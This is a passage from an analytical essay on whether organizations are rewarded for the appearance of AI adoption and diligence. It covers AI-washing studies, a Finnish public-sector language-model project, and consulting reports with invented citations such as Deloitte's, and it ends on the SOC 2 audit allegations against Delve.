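So firms were rewarded for appearance, but the people who rewarded them may not have known that it was only appearance. Consultants and management scholars were praising the techniques, so a director who believed them would have thought she was rewarding good management. Financial performance also raised a company's reputation, so the raters cared about results too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* describes a similar pattern for computing. Among 109 large companies, those the press mentioned more often alongside a then-fashionable technology, such as e-commerce or data warehousing, later had higher reputation scores.

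Share buybacks are a harder case because a company can get credit for announcing a plan and then not carry it out. In a buyback plan, the board authorizes the company to buy a certain number of its own shares. Investors tend to like these plans, which suggest that managers are confident and will return spare cash instead of spending it on themselves. But a plan sets no date for the purchases. Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied 544 plans that large American companies adopted between September 1986 and December 1990 in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*. In an average year, a company with a plan bought 9% of the shares available under it.

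Westphal and Zajac examined which companies did not carry out their plans. Companies bought less when their chief executives had more power over the board, and when their directors also sat on the boards of other companies that had neglected their plans. The study measured power in several ways, such as whether the chief executive also chaired the board and how many of the directors had joined since he or she took office. The effect was small, however. Companies whose chief executives were about one standard deviation more powerful than average had purchases only 0.4 percentage points lower a year. Much of the shortfall may have had ordinary causes, such as a lawsuit or a price war that used up the cash.

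*Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) measured what companies gained from plans they did not carry out, which the 2001 article does not do. It studied another promise to shareholders, long-term incentive plans meant to tie executives' pay to performance. In 54% of cases, the company never granted any shares under the plan. Using data on more than 400 corporations over ten years, Westphal and Zajac found that purely symbolic adoption could still bring a significant positive reaction from stockholders, and that it deterred more substantial reforms.

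In separate work on buybacks, Westphal and Zajac found no sign that investors valued the plans less as evidence built up that firms were neglecting them. *Pluralistic ignorance*, a survey of security analysts, helps to explain why. Analysts underestimated how many of their colleagues shared their doubts about the plans, and those who often talked to other analysts were less likely to make this mistake. The plans could therefore stay in favour with people who privately doubted them, as polished reports can.

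### Telling AI talk from AI use

To find out whether AI works the same way, researchers have to separate companies that use it from companies that only talk about it. AI washing is when an organization claims to use more AI, or better AI, than it does. It is hard to measure because outsiders learn about a company's AI mostly from the company itself.

Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, compared different kinds of statements about AI in filings to the American securities regulator by 653 companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at some point between 2017 and 2025. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. A passage counted as "operational" only if it named the technology and its application, and stated that the company or one of its units was already using it. A statement that the company routes customer requests with machine learning would qualify, but a plan to do so would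 not. A small language model sorted the passages but missed almost half of the operational ones, so Karasan corrected the totals using a sample of 1,000 that a human annotator had classified.

| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 |
| Operational passages per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 |
| Operational share of AI passages | 25.76% | 13.45% |
| Planned use, share | 7.04% | 5.97% |
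| General or uncertain, share | 66.36% | 80.58% |

Talk about AI grew 6.3-fold, while operational passages, which report actual use, grew 3.3-fold. The operational share also fell in annual reports alone, and changes in the mix of industries and filing types do not explain the drop. Karasan calls this dilution. In what he calls displacement, companies would talk about AI instead of using it, and reports of use would become rarer. The 2023 figures looked a little like displacement, because AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings while operational passages stayed just under nine. But operational passages then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. The share of passages about planned use hardly changed, so companies did not shift toward promising future use.

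Most of the growth was in the general or uncertain category, which makes the motive hard to determine. A company that warns shareholders that AI might make its products obsolete isn't trying to look modern, though it may want to look prudent in case of a lawsuit. Karasan concludes that the evidence does not establish legitimacy-seeking as the cause. The measure could also understate legitimacy-seeking, because nobody compared the statements with what the companies did, and a false claim to already use AI would count as operational. Several passages may describe the same system, and a company that uses AI without mentioning it does not appear in the data.

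Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, checked companies' AI language against their patents. For companies listed on China's stock exchanges, they estimated how often an annual report would be expected to use AI-related words, given the company's AI patents, finances and industry. They classified companies that on average exceeded this expectation between 2015 and 2020 as AI washers. They then compared borrowing costs, defined as interest, fees and other financial expenses divided by total liabilities. Borrowing costs averaged 1.69%.

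Until 2020, the AI washers' borrowing costs were roughly 30 to 40 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower than other companies'. In 2021 China published its 14th Five-Year Plan, which ranked AI first among seven frontier fields of science and technology, and the gap then shrank to between 10 and 15 basis points. Part of that narrowing had other causes. The main estimate, which allows for companies' finances and for trends in their industry and province, is that the washers' borrowing costs rose by 12.5 basis points relative to other companies'. For a company with liabilities of 1 billion yuan, that is 1.25 million yuan a year. The increase was 18 basis points for the third of washers with the most excess talk and statistically indistinguishable from zero for the third with the least.

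Lenders' favour faded, but it is uncertain whether any of it is left, because Xu and colleagues write in one place that the remaining gap loses statistical significance and in another that it stays significant. They attribute the change to attention, arguing that lenders had more reason to compare a company's claims with its patents once a government plan had made AI a national priority. Xu and colleagues did not observe any lender doing this, and the two groups' average costs had begun to converge the year before the plan. But consistent with their explanation, the increase in costs was larger for companies that many analysts followed, and smaller for companies close to banks or dependent on a few customers and suppliers, where lenders could rely on relationships instead.

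Patents are a poor measure of AI use, however. A retailer that buys a forecasting system from a supplier may use AI every day without inventing any, and this method could classify it as an AI washer. Leaving out software and telecommunications companies, which often protect AI by secrecy instead of patents, lowered the estimate only to 11 basis points, but that does not address companies that buy their AI. Because the method is relative, some companies will always use more AI words than expected, so it would find AI washing even in a country where every claim was true. Xu and colleagues support their reading by showing that companies with more excess talk were more likely to commit regulatory violations later. These companies were also more likely to receive government innovation subsidies, which is further evidence that talk is rewarded, although some of them may have deserved the money.

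The Chinese lenders seem to have learned to check whether companies follow through, which American investors in buybacks had not. Westphal and Zajac note that financial economists in those years hadn't considered that companies might ignore their own buyback plans, so investors had little prompting to check. China's plan may have supplied that prompting for AI. If so, how long companies can profit from AI talk depends on when their funders start checking whether they act on it.

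### Continuing after poor tests

Sometimes people do check whether an AI tool works, and what they find makes little difference. In *AI innovation at the boundaries*, Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026) spent nearly a year and a half observing a team in a Finnish public body as it developed a tool based on a language model. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*, the tool was meant to help claims specialists navigate a mass of scattered, frequently changing guidance on welfare benefits. The project continued even though the tool's answers were still not accurate, precise or consistent enough after repeated rounds of testing.

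Choroszewicz and Rannisto identified nine justifications that kept it going. Five were about the tool: it would save time, save money, ease the staff's workload and treat citizens more fairly, and people wanted it. The other four were about the way of working. They presented speed, boldness and experimentation as good, and setbacks as a normal part of innovation. Efficiency, staff well-being and fairness to citizens were especially persuasive together. In a Nordic welfare state, a manager who opposed the tool could seem to be opposing all three.

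*Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (2026) describes how, as the tool kept producing poor results, the team talked less about its answers and more about users' prompts and training, the format of the guidance documents, and whether the organization was "AI ready". Without knowing exactly why the tool failed, nobody could say what result would justify stopping. The team also expected better language models to solve the problem, an expectation that "proved wrong several times". In the university's release, Choroszewicz says such projects often continue "because a compelling set of justifications makes them hard to stop".

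This differs from adopting AI to impress outsiders, because the team was mostly persuading managers and consultants and may well have believed what it said. Still, the tool gained support because it stood for things the organization valued, when its performance gave little reason to support it. Choroszewicz and Rannisto studied a single project, so they can show which arguments people used but not whether the project would have ended without those arguments. Their account does suggest that it matters who judges the test. The claims specialists would have had to work with the tool's answers, but the innovators had more say over what the tool was for and how to interpret its failures.

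### Rewarding staff for using AI

Some employers reward the use of AI directly. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that he expected everyone to use AI and that performance reviews would include questions about it. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the consulting firm Accenture was tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools, and would consider regular use when deciding promotions. Employers can also measure use by counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which suppliers usually charge for.

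Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis predicts problems here, because an employer can measure how much employees use AI much more easily than whether it helps their work. An employee who needs a higher token count can have a model summarize documents that nobody wants summarized, and log-ins are even easier to produce. A manager may report rising use to the board as progress, and the board may repeat it to investors, even if none of them knows whether the work has improved.

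But a target for AI use can also be sensible. Learning to work with AI takes time that an employee could spend meeting this month's deadlines, while much of the benefit comes later and goes to the employer. An employee who thinks only of the deadlines will experiment too little, and a reward for use can correct that. This justifies only a temporary reward, because once staff know what the tools can do, they will use AI where it helps without a reward, and keeping the reward mainly encourages them to use it where it doesn't.

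Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. If the two figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve slightly more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may be useful, since programmers may be writing more tests or making each release larger. But a company that measured its gains from AI by coding activity would think they were up to six times as large as if it had counted releases.

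*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Among the 802 developers followed, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per person doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against the view that such orders produce only a show of activity, though software is where Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts the least show.

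But the result has limits. If the number of changes doubles and the same share is reversed, the firm has twice as many reversals to deal with. A developer told to double the number of changes can also split one change into two. And reversals reveal only the faults that somebody notices and thinks worth undoing. Given Demirer and colleagues' figures, it would be worth tracking how many of the changes reach a product that customers use.

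### Learning or display

Firms that adopt AI early and have no results may simply be experimenting. Abrahamson (1996) argued that managers adopt management fashions partly for social and psychological reasons, but also to learn which techniques would help when changes in technology or the economy have left their organization performing worse than it should. Copying a competitor can serve the same purpose if the competitor seems to have found something that works. In seven case studies of organizations adopting AI, *AI in Action* found that some moved from symbolic adoption to useful or transformative results, while for others the outcome was "illusionary".

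We can't tell from a failed project which of the two motives a firm had, because a good experiment can fail. Suppose managers think there is a 50% chance that a tool can be made to work, and that if it can, each round of development and testing has a 40% chance of success. A round costs €100,000, and success would be worth €1 million. The first round has a 20% chance of success and an expected return of €200,000, so the managers should pay for it even though it will probably fail.

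The chance that the tool can be made to work falls to 37.5% after one failed round, about 26% after two and 18% after three. A third round is still worth about €106,000, slightly more than it costs, but a fourth is worth only €71,000. Managers who care about results will therefore stop after three failures, while those who gain from having an AI project may continue.

The rapid improvement of models complicates this, because a team can reasonably raise its estimate and try again when a new one appears. But a team that wrongly expected each of the last few models to solve its problem should expect less from the next one. The Finnish team called its setbacks learning. Evidence of learning would be something it did differently as a result, such as restricting the tool to questions it answered well or setting a score below which the project would end.

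The best evidence of why an organization adopted AI would be what it decided before it saw the results. An organization running an experiment can define failure in advance and keep some staff working without the tool for comparison. One that mainly wants to be seen with AI has little use for either step, and may announce the project before the first test. Uses that outsiders can't see are also informative, since a company that wants results should be as keen on AI that checks invoices as on AI it can show to investors.

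Companies' later use of AI should also indicate why they talked about it. If they talked about AI in 2023 because they were exploring it, they should report more use by 2025 than companies that said little. The later rise in Karasan's operational passages fits this, but the study does not follow individual companies over time, so the companies that talked about AI may not be the ones that went on to use it. Staw and Epstein detected no financial gain after five years from the techniques they examined. AI may do better because the technology keeps improving, in which case firms that were learning should pull ahead of those that were only talking.

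An employer that sets targets for AI use could run a simpler test on its own records. It could check whether it drops the target for workers after finding that AI slows down the kind of work they do. If it keeps the target, it is no longer using it to learn where AI helps.

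## What happened to consulting firms whose reports had invented sources?

Consulting reports are a good test of whether clients reward accuracy. Clients spend large sums on them, and it can take years to find out whether the advice was right, if anyone ever does. But invented references only hurt clients who needed them to be real, so whether clients reward accuracy depends on what they are paying for.

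### What clients buy

A company may hire consultants because they know something it doesn't, such as how its competitors run their warehouses. It may also hire them to support a decision it has already made. A chief executive who wants to close a factory will meet less resistance if a famous firm recommends the closure. The unread econometric analyses that Meyer and Rowan describe are an early example of this second service. Alvesson (2011), who studies firms that sell expertise, places many of them in the "institutionalized myths" business. They lack a clear product and struggle to demonstrate specific results, so they depend heavily on rhetoric, partly to persuade themselves.

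*Consultants as legitimizers* (Bouwmeester and van Werven, 2011) examined four public-sector decisions on which two consultants had written opposing reports, one supporting the decision-maker and the other playing devil's advocate. The study compared the arguments in the reports and included interviews with their writers. It found that consultants who legitimize a decision are often suspected of being the decision-maker's political allies, and that they invest in their approach to counter this suspicion.

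A long list of references can make a report look independent, and AI has made such lists easier to produce. But a disputed decision attracts readers who want the report to be wrong, and some of them hire their own consultants. A report with false references may then harm its buyer more than having no report would. So even a client that only wants legitimacy has some reason to pay for accuracy if it expects organized opposition.

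The best evidence that clients get more than legitimacy comes from Belgium, where companies must tell the tax authority each year how much they sold to each business customer. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) uses these records for 2002–2023 to identify clients of the ten largest strategy and management consultancies. It finds the first year in which a company spent at least €50,000 on these consultancies and at least three times its average over the previous three years. The main analysis follows 296 such companies, which spent about €600,000 each in that year, or 3% of their wage bill. Fewer than 40% were still buying a year later.

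Bijnens and colleagues compared the clients with companies that never hired any of the ten consultancies. They weighted these companies to follow the same path, on average, as the clients in the four years before the consulting. The estimated effect of consulting is the difference between the two groups afterwards.

| Outcome, averaged over the year of hiring and the next four | Estimated change |
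|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +3.6% |
| Revenue per worker | +5.8% |
| Average wage | +2.7% |
| Employment | about −2.5% (not statistically significant) |
| Total revenue and value added | about +1% (not statistically significant) |

The gain in value added per worker grew over time and was larger in companies that had been less productive beforehand. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 7%. Profit margins barely changed. Workers' share of value added did not fall, which counts against the view, popular among economists, that consultants mainly help owners and managers take money from employees.

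Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may partly reflect which companies choose to hire consultants. For example, a new chief executive who is determined to reorganize may hire consultants but might have raised productivity without them. The method can't rule this out because it makes the two groups match before the hiring, which removes any early sign that the clients were already changing.

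Even if consulting caused the whole gain, some of it could have come through legitimation. Suppose managers want to drop a failing product, the board hesitates, and a consultant's endorsement persuades it. Value added per worker rises once the product is gone, and the tax records look the same whether the consultants supplied the idea or only endorsed it. Bijnens and colleagues say that legitimation may enable managers to do what they otherwise could not.

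They also surveyed 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants. Of the academics, 64% agreed that consultants mainly help to carry out tough decisions by reducing resistance and lending legitimacy, as did 52% of the consultants. That consultants improve productivity was accepted by 51% of the academics and 79% of the consultants. If the same consultants answered both questions, at least 31% must have agreed with both. One consultant wrote that clients use consultants to reach agreed conclusions faster and "sell them more convincingly to stakeholders".

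The study is less informative about the reports that have caused trouble since 2025. It excludes government clients, and it also excludes the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) because most of their income comes from audit and tax work. Its data end in 2023, when few consultants can have been drafting with language models for long. It also measures whole engagements, which can include workshops and months of help with implementation. This work may help a client a lot even if the references in the final report are worthless.

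### The cases

Deloitte wrote an A$440,000 review for the Australian government of the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pausing their payments. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the first version cited three nonexistent academic works and included the made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge reported problems less than a month after the department published it. The faulty version stayed on the department's website from July until early October, when the department replaced it on the Friday before a long weekend. The revised version had a rewritten reference list, with more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes removed.

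Deloitte agreed to give up the last instalment of its fee as a partial refund. The Associated Press reported the refund at the time. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) sent a letter of apology to Natalie James, the head of the department.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte a larger fee, about C$1.6 million, for a report on its shortage of nurses and doctors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes several fake studies in the report that carried the names of real researchers. The Independent, a local news outlet, exposed them in November 2025, about six months after the province released the report. Deloitte's Canadian firm stood by its recommendations and promised to correct a small number of citations, saying the corrections did not affect the findings.

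Nine months later, Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, reported that a public watchdog had concluded it could not investigate the matter. Internal emails also showed that Deloitte had helped to write the government's reply to The Independent's investigation. This looks much like the mutual face-saving that Meyer and Rowan describe, here between a buyer and its supplier. It may simply have been routine, since officials who have to answer a journalist's questions about a document will naturally ask whoever wrote it. But Deloitte had an obvious interest in how the government described the errors, and the public could not see its involvement.

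In 2026 two of Deloitte's rivals had similar trouble. KPMG withdrew a report on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and in August reports by PwC came under scrutiny. GPTZero, which found some of the errors, sells software that detects AI-written text, so it profits when a famous firm is embarrassed. This conflict of interest casts little doubt on its claim that a reference doesn't exist, because anyone can look the reference up. It is a bigger concern for GPTZero's claims that AI wrote particular passages, which readers can't verify, and for its choice of which firms to examine.

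Consulting firms also publish reports at their own expense to attract clients. Nobody can demand a refund for such a report, and the firm can withdraw it quickly. The main risk is that potential clients will remember the mistakes, which seems most likely when AI made them in a report about AI.

The Wellington case differs from the others because the known errors are in the figures. The city council's new chief executive commissioned a staffing review from Deloitte in August 2025, the same month Rudge's complaint became public in Australia. News Wire's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report* (2026) reports that the council released the review that November, and that Deloitte concluded the city had 330 more staff than it needed, or 18.5% of the total. Council papers later revealed double counting and a NZ$21.5 million overstatement. According to the RNZ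 story in IT Brief New Zealand's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026), Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles.

The claim about AI comes from the mayor, Andrew Little, who told a radio interviewer in September 2026 that AI had written "large chunks" of the report but did not say which ones. He may be right, but the case is better evidence about how well reports are checked than about AI, because people made double-counting errors in spreadsheets long before language models existed and none of the faults described so far is an invented source.

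The Wellington council report is also a good example of how a firm can shift the job of checking to its client. The council paid Deloitte NZ$435,000 for advice on how many people to employ. Cross (2026) notes in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* that the fine print said the assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on the report to make decisions. Deloitte had not offered a refund. Disclaimers of this kind limit a firm's liability, and a cautious lawyer might add one to a sound report, but this one left the council with advice it couldn't use until somebody had checked it.

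In the latest case, the Western Australian government paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities in Perth. On 12 October, *Western Australia merger 'could pay for itself 16 times over'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported the analysis's main conclusion and said that university staff and administrators had promised to fight the plan. Within days, internet users found that the analysis cited sources that did not exist. Deloitte called these minor errors, and the government told it to correct and reissue the report.

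*Guardian Australia* then checked the sums in Deloitte's report. In one case, two costs of merging Curtin University with the University of Western Australia came to A$659 million, but the report gave their total as A$399 million. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 25 October that the Western Australian government had asked for its money back. The government also said it had been told that the errors did not change the modelling or the findings. A month later, *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (Cedar News, 2026) reported that the state had suspended Deloitte from government work.

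Deloitte disclosed in the Western Australian report that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarize information and proofread, whereas in the federal case it disclosed its AI use only in the revised version. So the firm had become more open about using AI, but readers still couldn't rely on the report's references. Bromley and Powell would call this means–ends decoupling if the purpose of disclosure is to keep errors out. But disclosure may also be useful for showing suspicious readers where to look.

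### Did the citations matter?

Deloitte updated its Australian report "to correct those citations and reference list entries which contained errors", according to a note in the revised version that the programmer Willison (2025) copied on his blog. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. If that is true, it suggests that the findings did not depend on the faulty citations.

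The references may have been decoration, added by somebody (or a language model) after the findings were written because a serious report has references. Removing them would then change nothing, because nobody had relied on them. Or the findings may have had separate support. A review of a computer system can rest on interviews with staff, the system's own documentation and tests of how it applies the rules. The academic literature would then be background, and a mistake in it need not affect the findings.

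Both could be true, since a writer who already has good evidence may still add invented sources for show. The client needs real evidence that someone outside the firm can examine.

Comparing the two versions of the report would help settle this. For each deleted reference, a reader could check the sentence it supported. If the sentence still makes the same claim without a source, the reader can ask what else in the report supports it. If Deloitte substituted a real source, that source may well be sound, but it can't be why the writers made the claim in July. If Deloitte softened or removed the sentence, the correction changed the content, at least slightly.

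The invented court quotation is the hardest item to explain as harmless background. The system Deloitte reviewed cuts off people's income under rules that Parliament wrote and courts interpret, so readers need to know what judges have said to assess whether it operates lawfully. Deloitte could still have reached the right conclusion from other cases or from the legislation itself, but it would need to cite them.

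Rudge objects to more than the citations. In PQ Magazine's *AI errors 'star' in Deloitte report*, he argues that the recommendations can't be trusted because AI did the core analysis and they rest on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". He has a stronger case if he means that the client no longer has a good reason to believe the recommendations. If he means that they must be wrong, he goes too far, because AI can do good analysis and a bad method sometimes gives a right answer.

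An invented reference can be a serious warning even when the error itself is harmless. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that one consulting team in five is careless, and that careless teams leave an invented reference in half of their reports, while careful teams do so in one report in fifty. A reader who finds an invented reference should then raise the probability that the team was careless from 20% to 86%. Deleting the reference doesn't lower that probability, so the reader still has reason to doubt the calculations, the interview notes and everything else that only the team has seen.

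This pattern appeared in Western Australia, where critics first found the false references and journalists then found that the costs didn't add up. A buyer who accepted the reference errors as minor and stopped checking would have missed an A$260 million error.

Even so, the claim that the findings survived could be correct. Somebody may have typed a wrong total into the appendix while the model used the right components. Or, if the sixteenfold return applied to this merger and depended on the wrong total, correcting the costs would reduce it to just under tenfold, which still favours the merger.

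But that makes the estimated benefits much more important, and critics attacked those too. Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as 'nonsense'* (2026) reports complaints about flawed assumptions and "nice round numbers", and describes how Andrew Deeks, the head of Murdoch University, ridiculed some of the projected gains. Deeks was not neutral, because he was defending his own university against a merger, but his criticism would stand even if every reference were real. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) adds that analyses of past mergers cast doubt on the benefits.

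In the Australian federal case and in Newfoundland, Deloitte itself declared its findings unaffected. The Western Australian government had been "told" the same, and Deloitte seems the most likely source. A firm that has just apologized for its checking is poorly placed to judge how far the errors extend. A client could check by paying someone else to repeat the main calculation without seeing the original answer. For a cost-benefit analysis priced at A$166,000, that might cost a good part of the original fee, so a client might reasonably decline, but so would one that mainly wanted a presentable document back.

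### What the firms lost

| Report | Fee | Known consequence for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australian welfare penalties | A$440,000 | Partial refund and apology |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador health staffing | About C$1.6 million | Corrections; the watchdog said it could not investigate |
| KPMG, agentic AI | No known client | Withdrawal of the report |
| Deloitte, Wellington council staffing | NZ$435,000 | No refund offered as of September 2026 |
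| Deloitte, Western Australian universities | A$166,000 | Refund sought; suspension from state government work |

The report with the largest fee in the table led to one of the lightest known penalties, and the report with the smallest fee led to the heaviest. The clients probably explain these differences more than the errors do. In Newfoundland the government worked with Deloitte on its public response, while in Western Australia it faced angry universities and a national newspaper that kept finding mistakes.

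A refund is a weak deterrent on its own, because firms pay it only if somebody finds the error. If outsiders catch one in twenty faulty reports, full refunds of a A$166,000 fee would cost the firm an average of A$8,300 per faulty report, and partial refunds would cost it less.

A suspension can cost far more. Suppose a firm does A$10 million of work a year for a state and makes a 20% profit on it. Losing six months of this work would cost the firm A$1 million in profit, about six times the fee for the universities report. The loss would be smaller if the firm could move its staff to other clients, and larger if other governments also suspended it.

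Later contracts are therefore the closest measure of reward, and the Western Australian suspension is the clearest sign so far that clients may take them away. It is hard to tell whether the state was punishing the errors or the publicity. It knew about the invented references by 22 October and asked only for corrections. It demanded a quick refund after the newspaper's findings, and the suspension came later still. The government may have become stricter because the wrong sums were more serious than the false references, or equally because the story wouldn't go away. Firms that expect punishment for errors will check their work more carefully, but if they expect it for publicity, they might also try to keep their reports confidential.

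The federal case should have warned other buyers, but its effect on them is uncertain. Wellington had already hired Deloitte when the Australian refund became public, but it received the finished review afterwards and could have checked it with the refund in mind. The web address of the Western Australian analysis labels it a final report from 2025. If Deloitte delivered it then, officials had it for most of a year before outsiders found the problems in a matter of days.

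A better measure would compare the government work that Deloitte won in the year after October 2025 with what it won in the year before. A fall might only mean that governments were spending less on consultants, so Deloitte's change should also be compared with its rivals'. That is harder now that KPMG and PwC have run into trouble of their own. If clients believe that all the large firms have the same weakness, they have little to gain by switching, and Deloitte could keep its market share even if every client cared about accuracy. Clients can favour a supplier that checks its work only if they can tell which one does.

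Governments can also respond by keeping the same firm but changing what its contracts require, which a count of contracts would not show.

### The reports nobody has checked

These cases show that unchecked output reached clients and the public under the names of firms that charge a great deal for their judgement. We can't tell from them how often this happens. If outsiders find half of all faulty reports, five known ones imply a total of ten, but if outsiders find only one in twenty, the total is a hundred.

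The cases also come from published reports, which outsiders can check. Rudge could read the welfare review because the department published it, and internet users could look up the references on university mergers for the same reason. A private company's strategy report normally stays in the company. Deloitte may appear often in the list because it checks its work less than its rivals do, because it writes more reports that governments publish, or because journalists have searched its work harder since the first scandal.

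In Australia, Newfoundland and Western Australia, outsiders exposed the invented references after the client had accepted the report. When a client finds a false reference in a draft, though, it asks the consultants to fix it and the public never hears about it. So nearly every scandal will involve a client whose checks failed, even if most clients' checks work.

An auditor-general could get a much better estimate by drawing 200 recent published consulting reports at random and checking every reference. Also checking reports from before 2022 would show how many references were already wrong when people wrote everything, much as Zhao and colleagues did for scientific papers. If none of the 200 recent reports contained an invented source, the rate would probably be below about 1.5%, and the known cases would look like rare accidents. The auditor could also ask clients for their comments on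 the drafts to learn how many false references they had caught before publication.

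## Do compliance and official documents reward appearance?

A company can stop commissioning consultants' reports it finds useless, but it has much less choice about documents that a law, a regulator or a large customer requires. People therefore keep producing them whether or not anybody learns from them. If the reader only needs the document to exist, the work will tend to go to whoever can produce an acceptable one most quickly and cheaply, and language models help with both.

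Take a procurement officer whose employer buys software only from suppliers with a security report. She can complete her file by attaching the report. If she reads it and finds a weakness, she has to turn down a supplier her colleagues want, ask for an exception, or approve the purchase knowing about the problem. She is safest with a report she hasn't read closely, so she has a reason to prefer unchecked output even when checking would take no time or money.

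But rules also give some people a reason to look for mistakes. People who lose from an official decision can often challenge the evidence for it in court, and lying to a government agency can be a crime. So although required documents probably go unread more often than most, a false statement in one can have serious consequences if somebody does read it.

### Audits that check the system instead of the work

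In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors couldn't watch every doctor or lecturer, so they examined the systems that organizations used to check themselves, which Power called the "control of control". A hospital's auditors might ask whether it has a procedure for reviewing deaths and whether a committee sees the results, without judging whether any patient received the right treatment.

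If a hospital's reviews do catch bad treatment, confirming that they work is a better use of an auditor's time than sitting in on a few operations. But the auditor has to assume that staff follow the procedure as written and that following it prevents harm, and a well-written procedure is poor evidence of either.

Power thought auditing could fail in two ways. One is decoupling, where a few specialists produce the audit paperwork while everyone else works as before. The other, which Power called colonization, is where the audit determines how people work, so that staff do whatever leaves a good record.

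AI makes decoupling much easier. Suppose a bank has to show that people review its AI-written letters to customers. A language model could write the review policy and fill the review log with plausible comments, and an auditor who inspected only those two documents would be satisfied. Power's evidence was mostly British and qualitative, so the book is better at explaining how audits become disconnected from the work than at estimating how often they do.

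The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the presence of these structures as evidence of compliance without examining whether they worked. They were most likely to do this when the person suing had little power, and when they had to rule on something nobody could observe directly.

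Employers had in effect decided among themselves what compliance looked like, and the courts then accepted their answer. Some of that deference may have been deserved, since a working grievance procedure is good evidence of an employer's intentions. The study also could not count disputes that settled early, because they produced no judicial opinion. Still, if courts come to treat written AI policies the same way, a firm could gain legal protection from a document generated in a few minutes.

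### What Delve's accusers allege

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that helps companies pass security audits, of supplying audit documents without the security they described. The dispute is about SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects its customers' data.

No law requires a SOC 2 report. But large companies' procurement teams demand one from software suppliers, so a startup without one can struggle to sell to them (Chio, 2026, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*). Chio runs a company that assesses suppliers' risks, and so has a commercial interest in doubts about SOC 2, but this account of why buyers want the reports is uncontroversial.

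The company under audit describes its systems and lists its safeguards, called controls, such as encrypting laptops or testing backups. The auditor decides how to test each control, examines the evidence and writes the conclusions. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period of months. Even a careful report is an audit of controls in Power's sense and does not show that the data is safe.

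The auditor has to be independent because the company pays for the audit and wants a clean result, while the customers who rely on it can't inspect the company themselves. The audit is useful to those customers only if the auditor was free to reach a different conclusion. An auditor who had set up the company's controls would be judging their own work.

Delve's founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, left MIT in 2023 to start the company, which raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. They promised that AI would make companies compliant in days instead of months. In December 2025 an anonymous email told several hundred customers that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) analysed the leaked files. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who worked for one of those customers and compared notes with others.

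| Issue | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the conclusions | Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and audit firms signed them | Licensed, independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
| Shared wording | Delve filled in each customer's details on its own master template | Common standards lead to similar wording, and auditors supplied the templates |
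| Board minutes and forms | Customers could accept ready-made records of meetings and tests that never happened | These were starting points that customers had to review and edit |
| The auditors | Supposedly American firms were certification mills operating from India | The firms are accredited, and other compliance platforms use them too |

The best-known figure in the affair is that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. That figure comes from DeepDelver's text search, which found only that two sentences each appeared in 493 of the reports. One was an awkward sentence about scanning devices, and the other mentioned "networking devices, virtual servers, etc." Companies using the same template could innocently share those sentences, so the search supports Delve's explanation about as well as the accusation.

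A shared standard can explain why companies list the same controls, but not why all 259 Type II reports would describe the same circumstances. According to DeepDelver, every one contained the same statement that the auditor could not test how the company deletes data after a customer leaves, because no customer had left. Every one also stated that there had been no significant changes among key staff. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for the three months that DeepDelver gives as the review period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 590,000.

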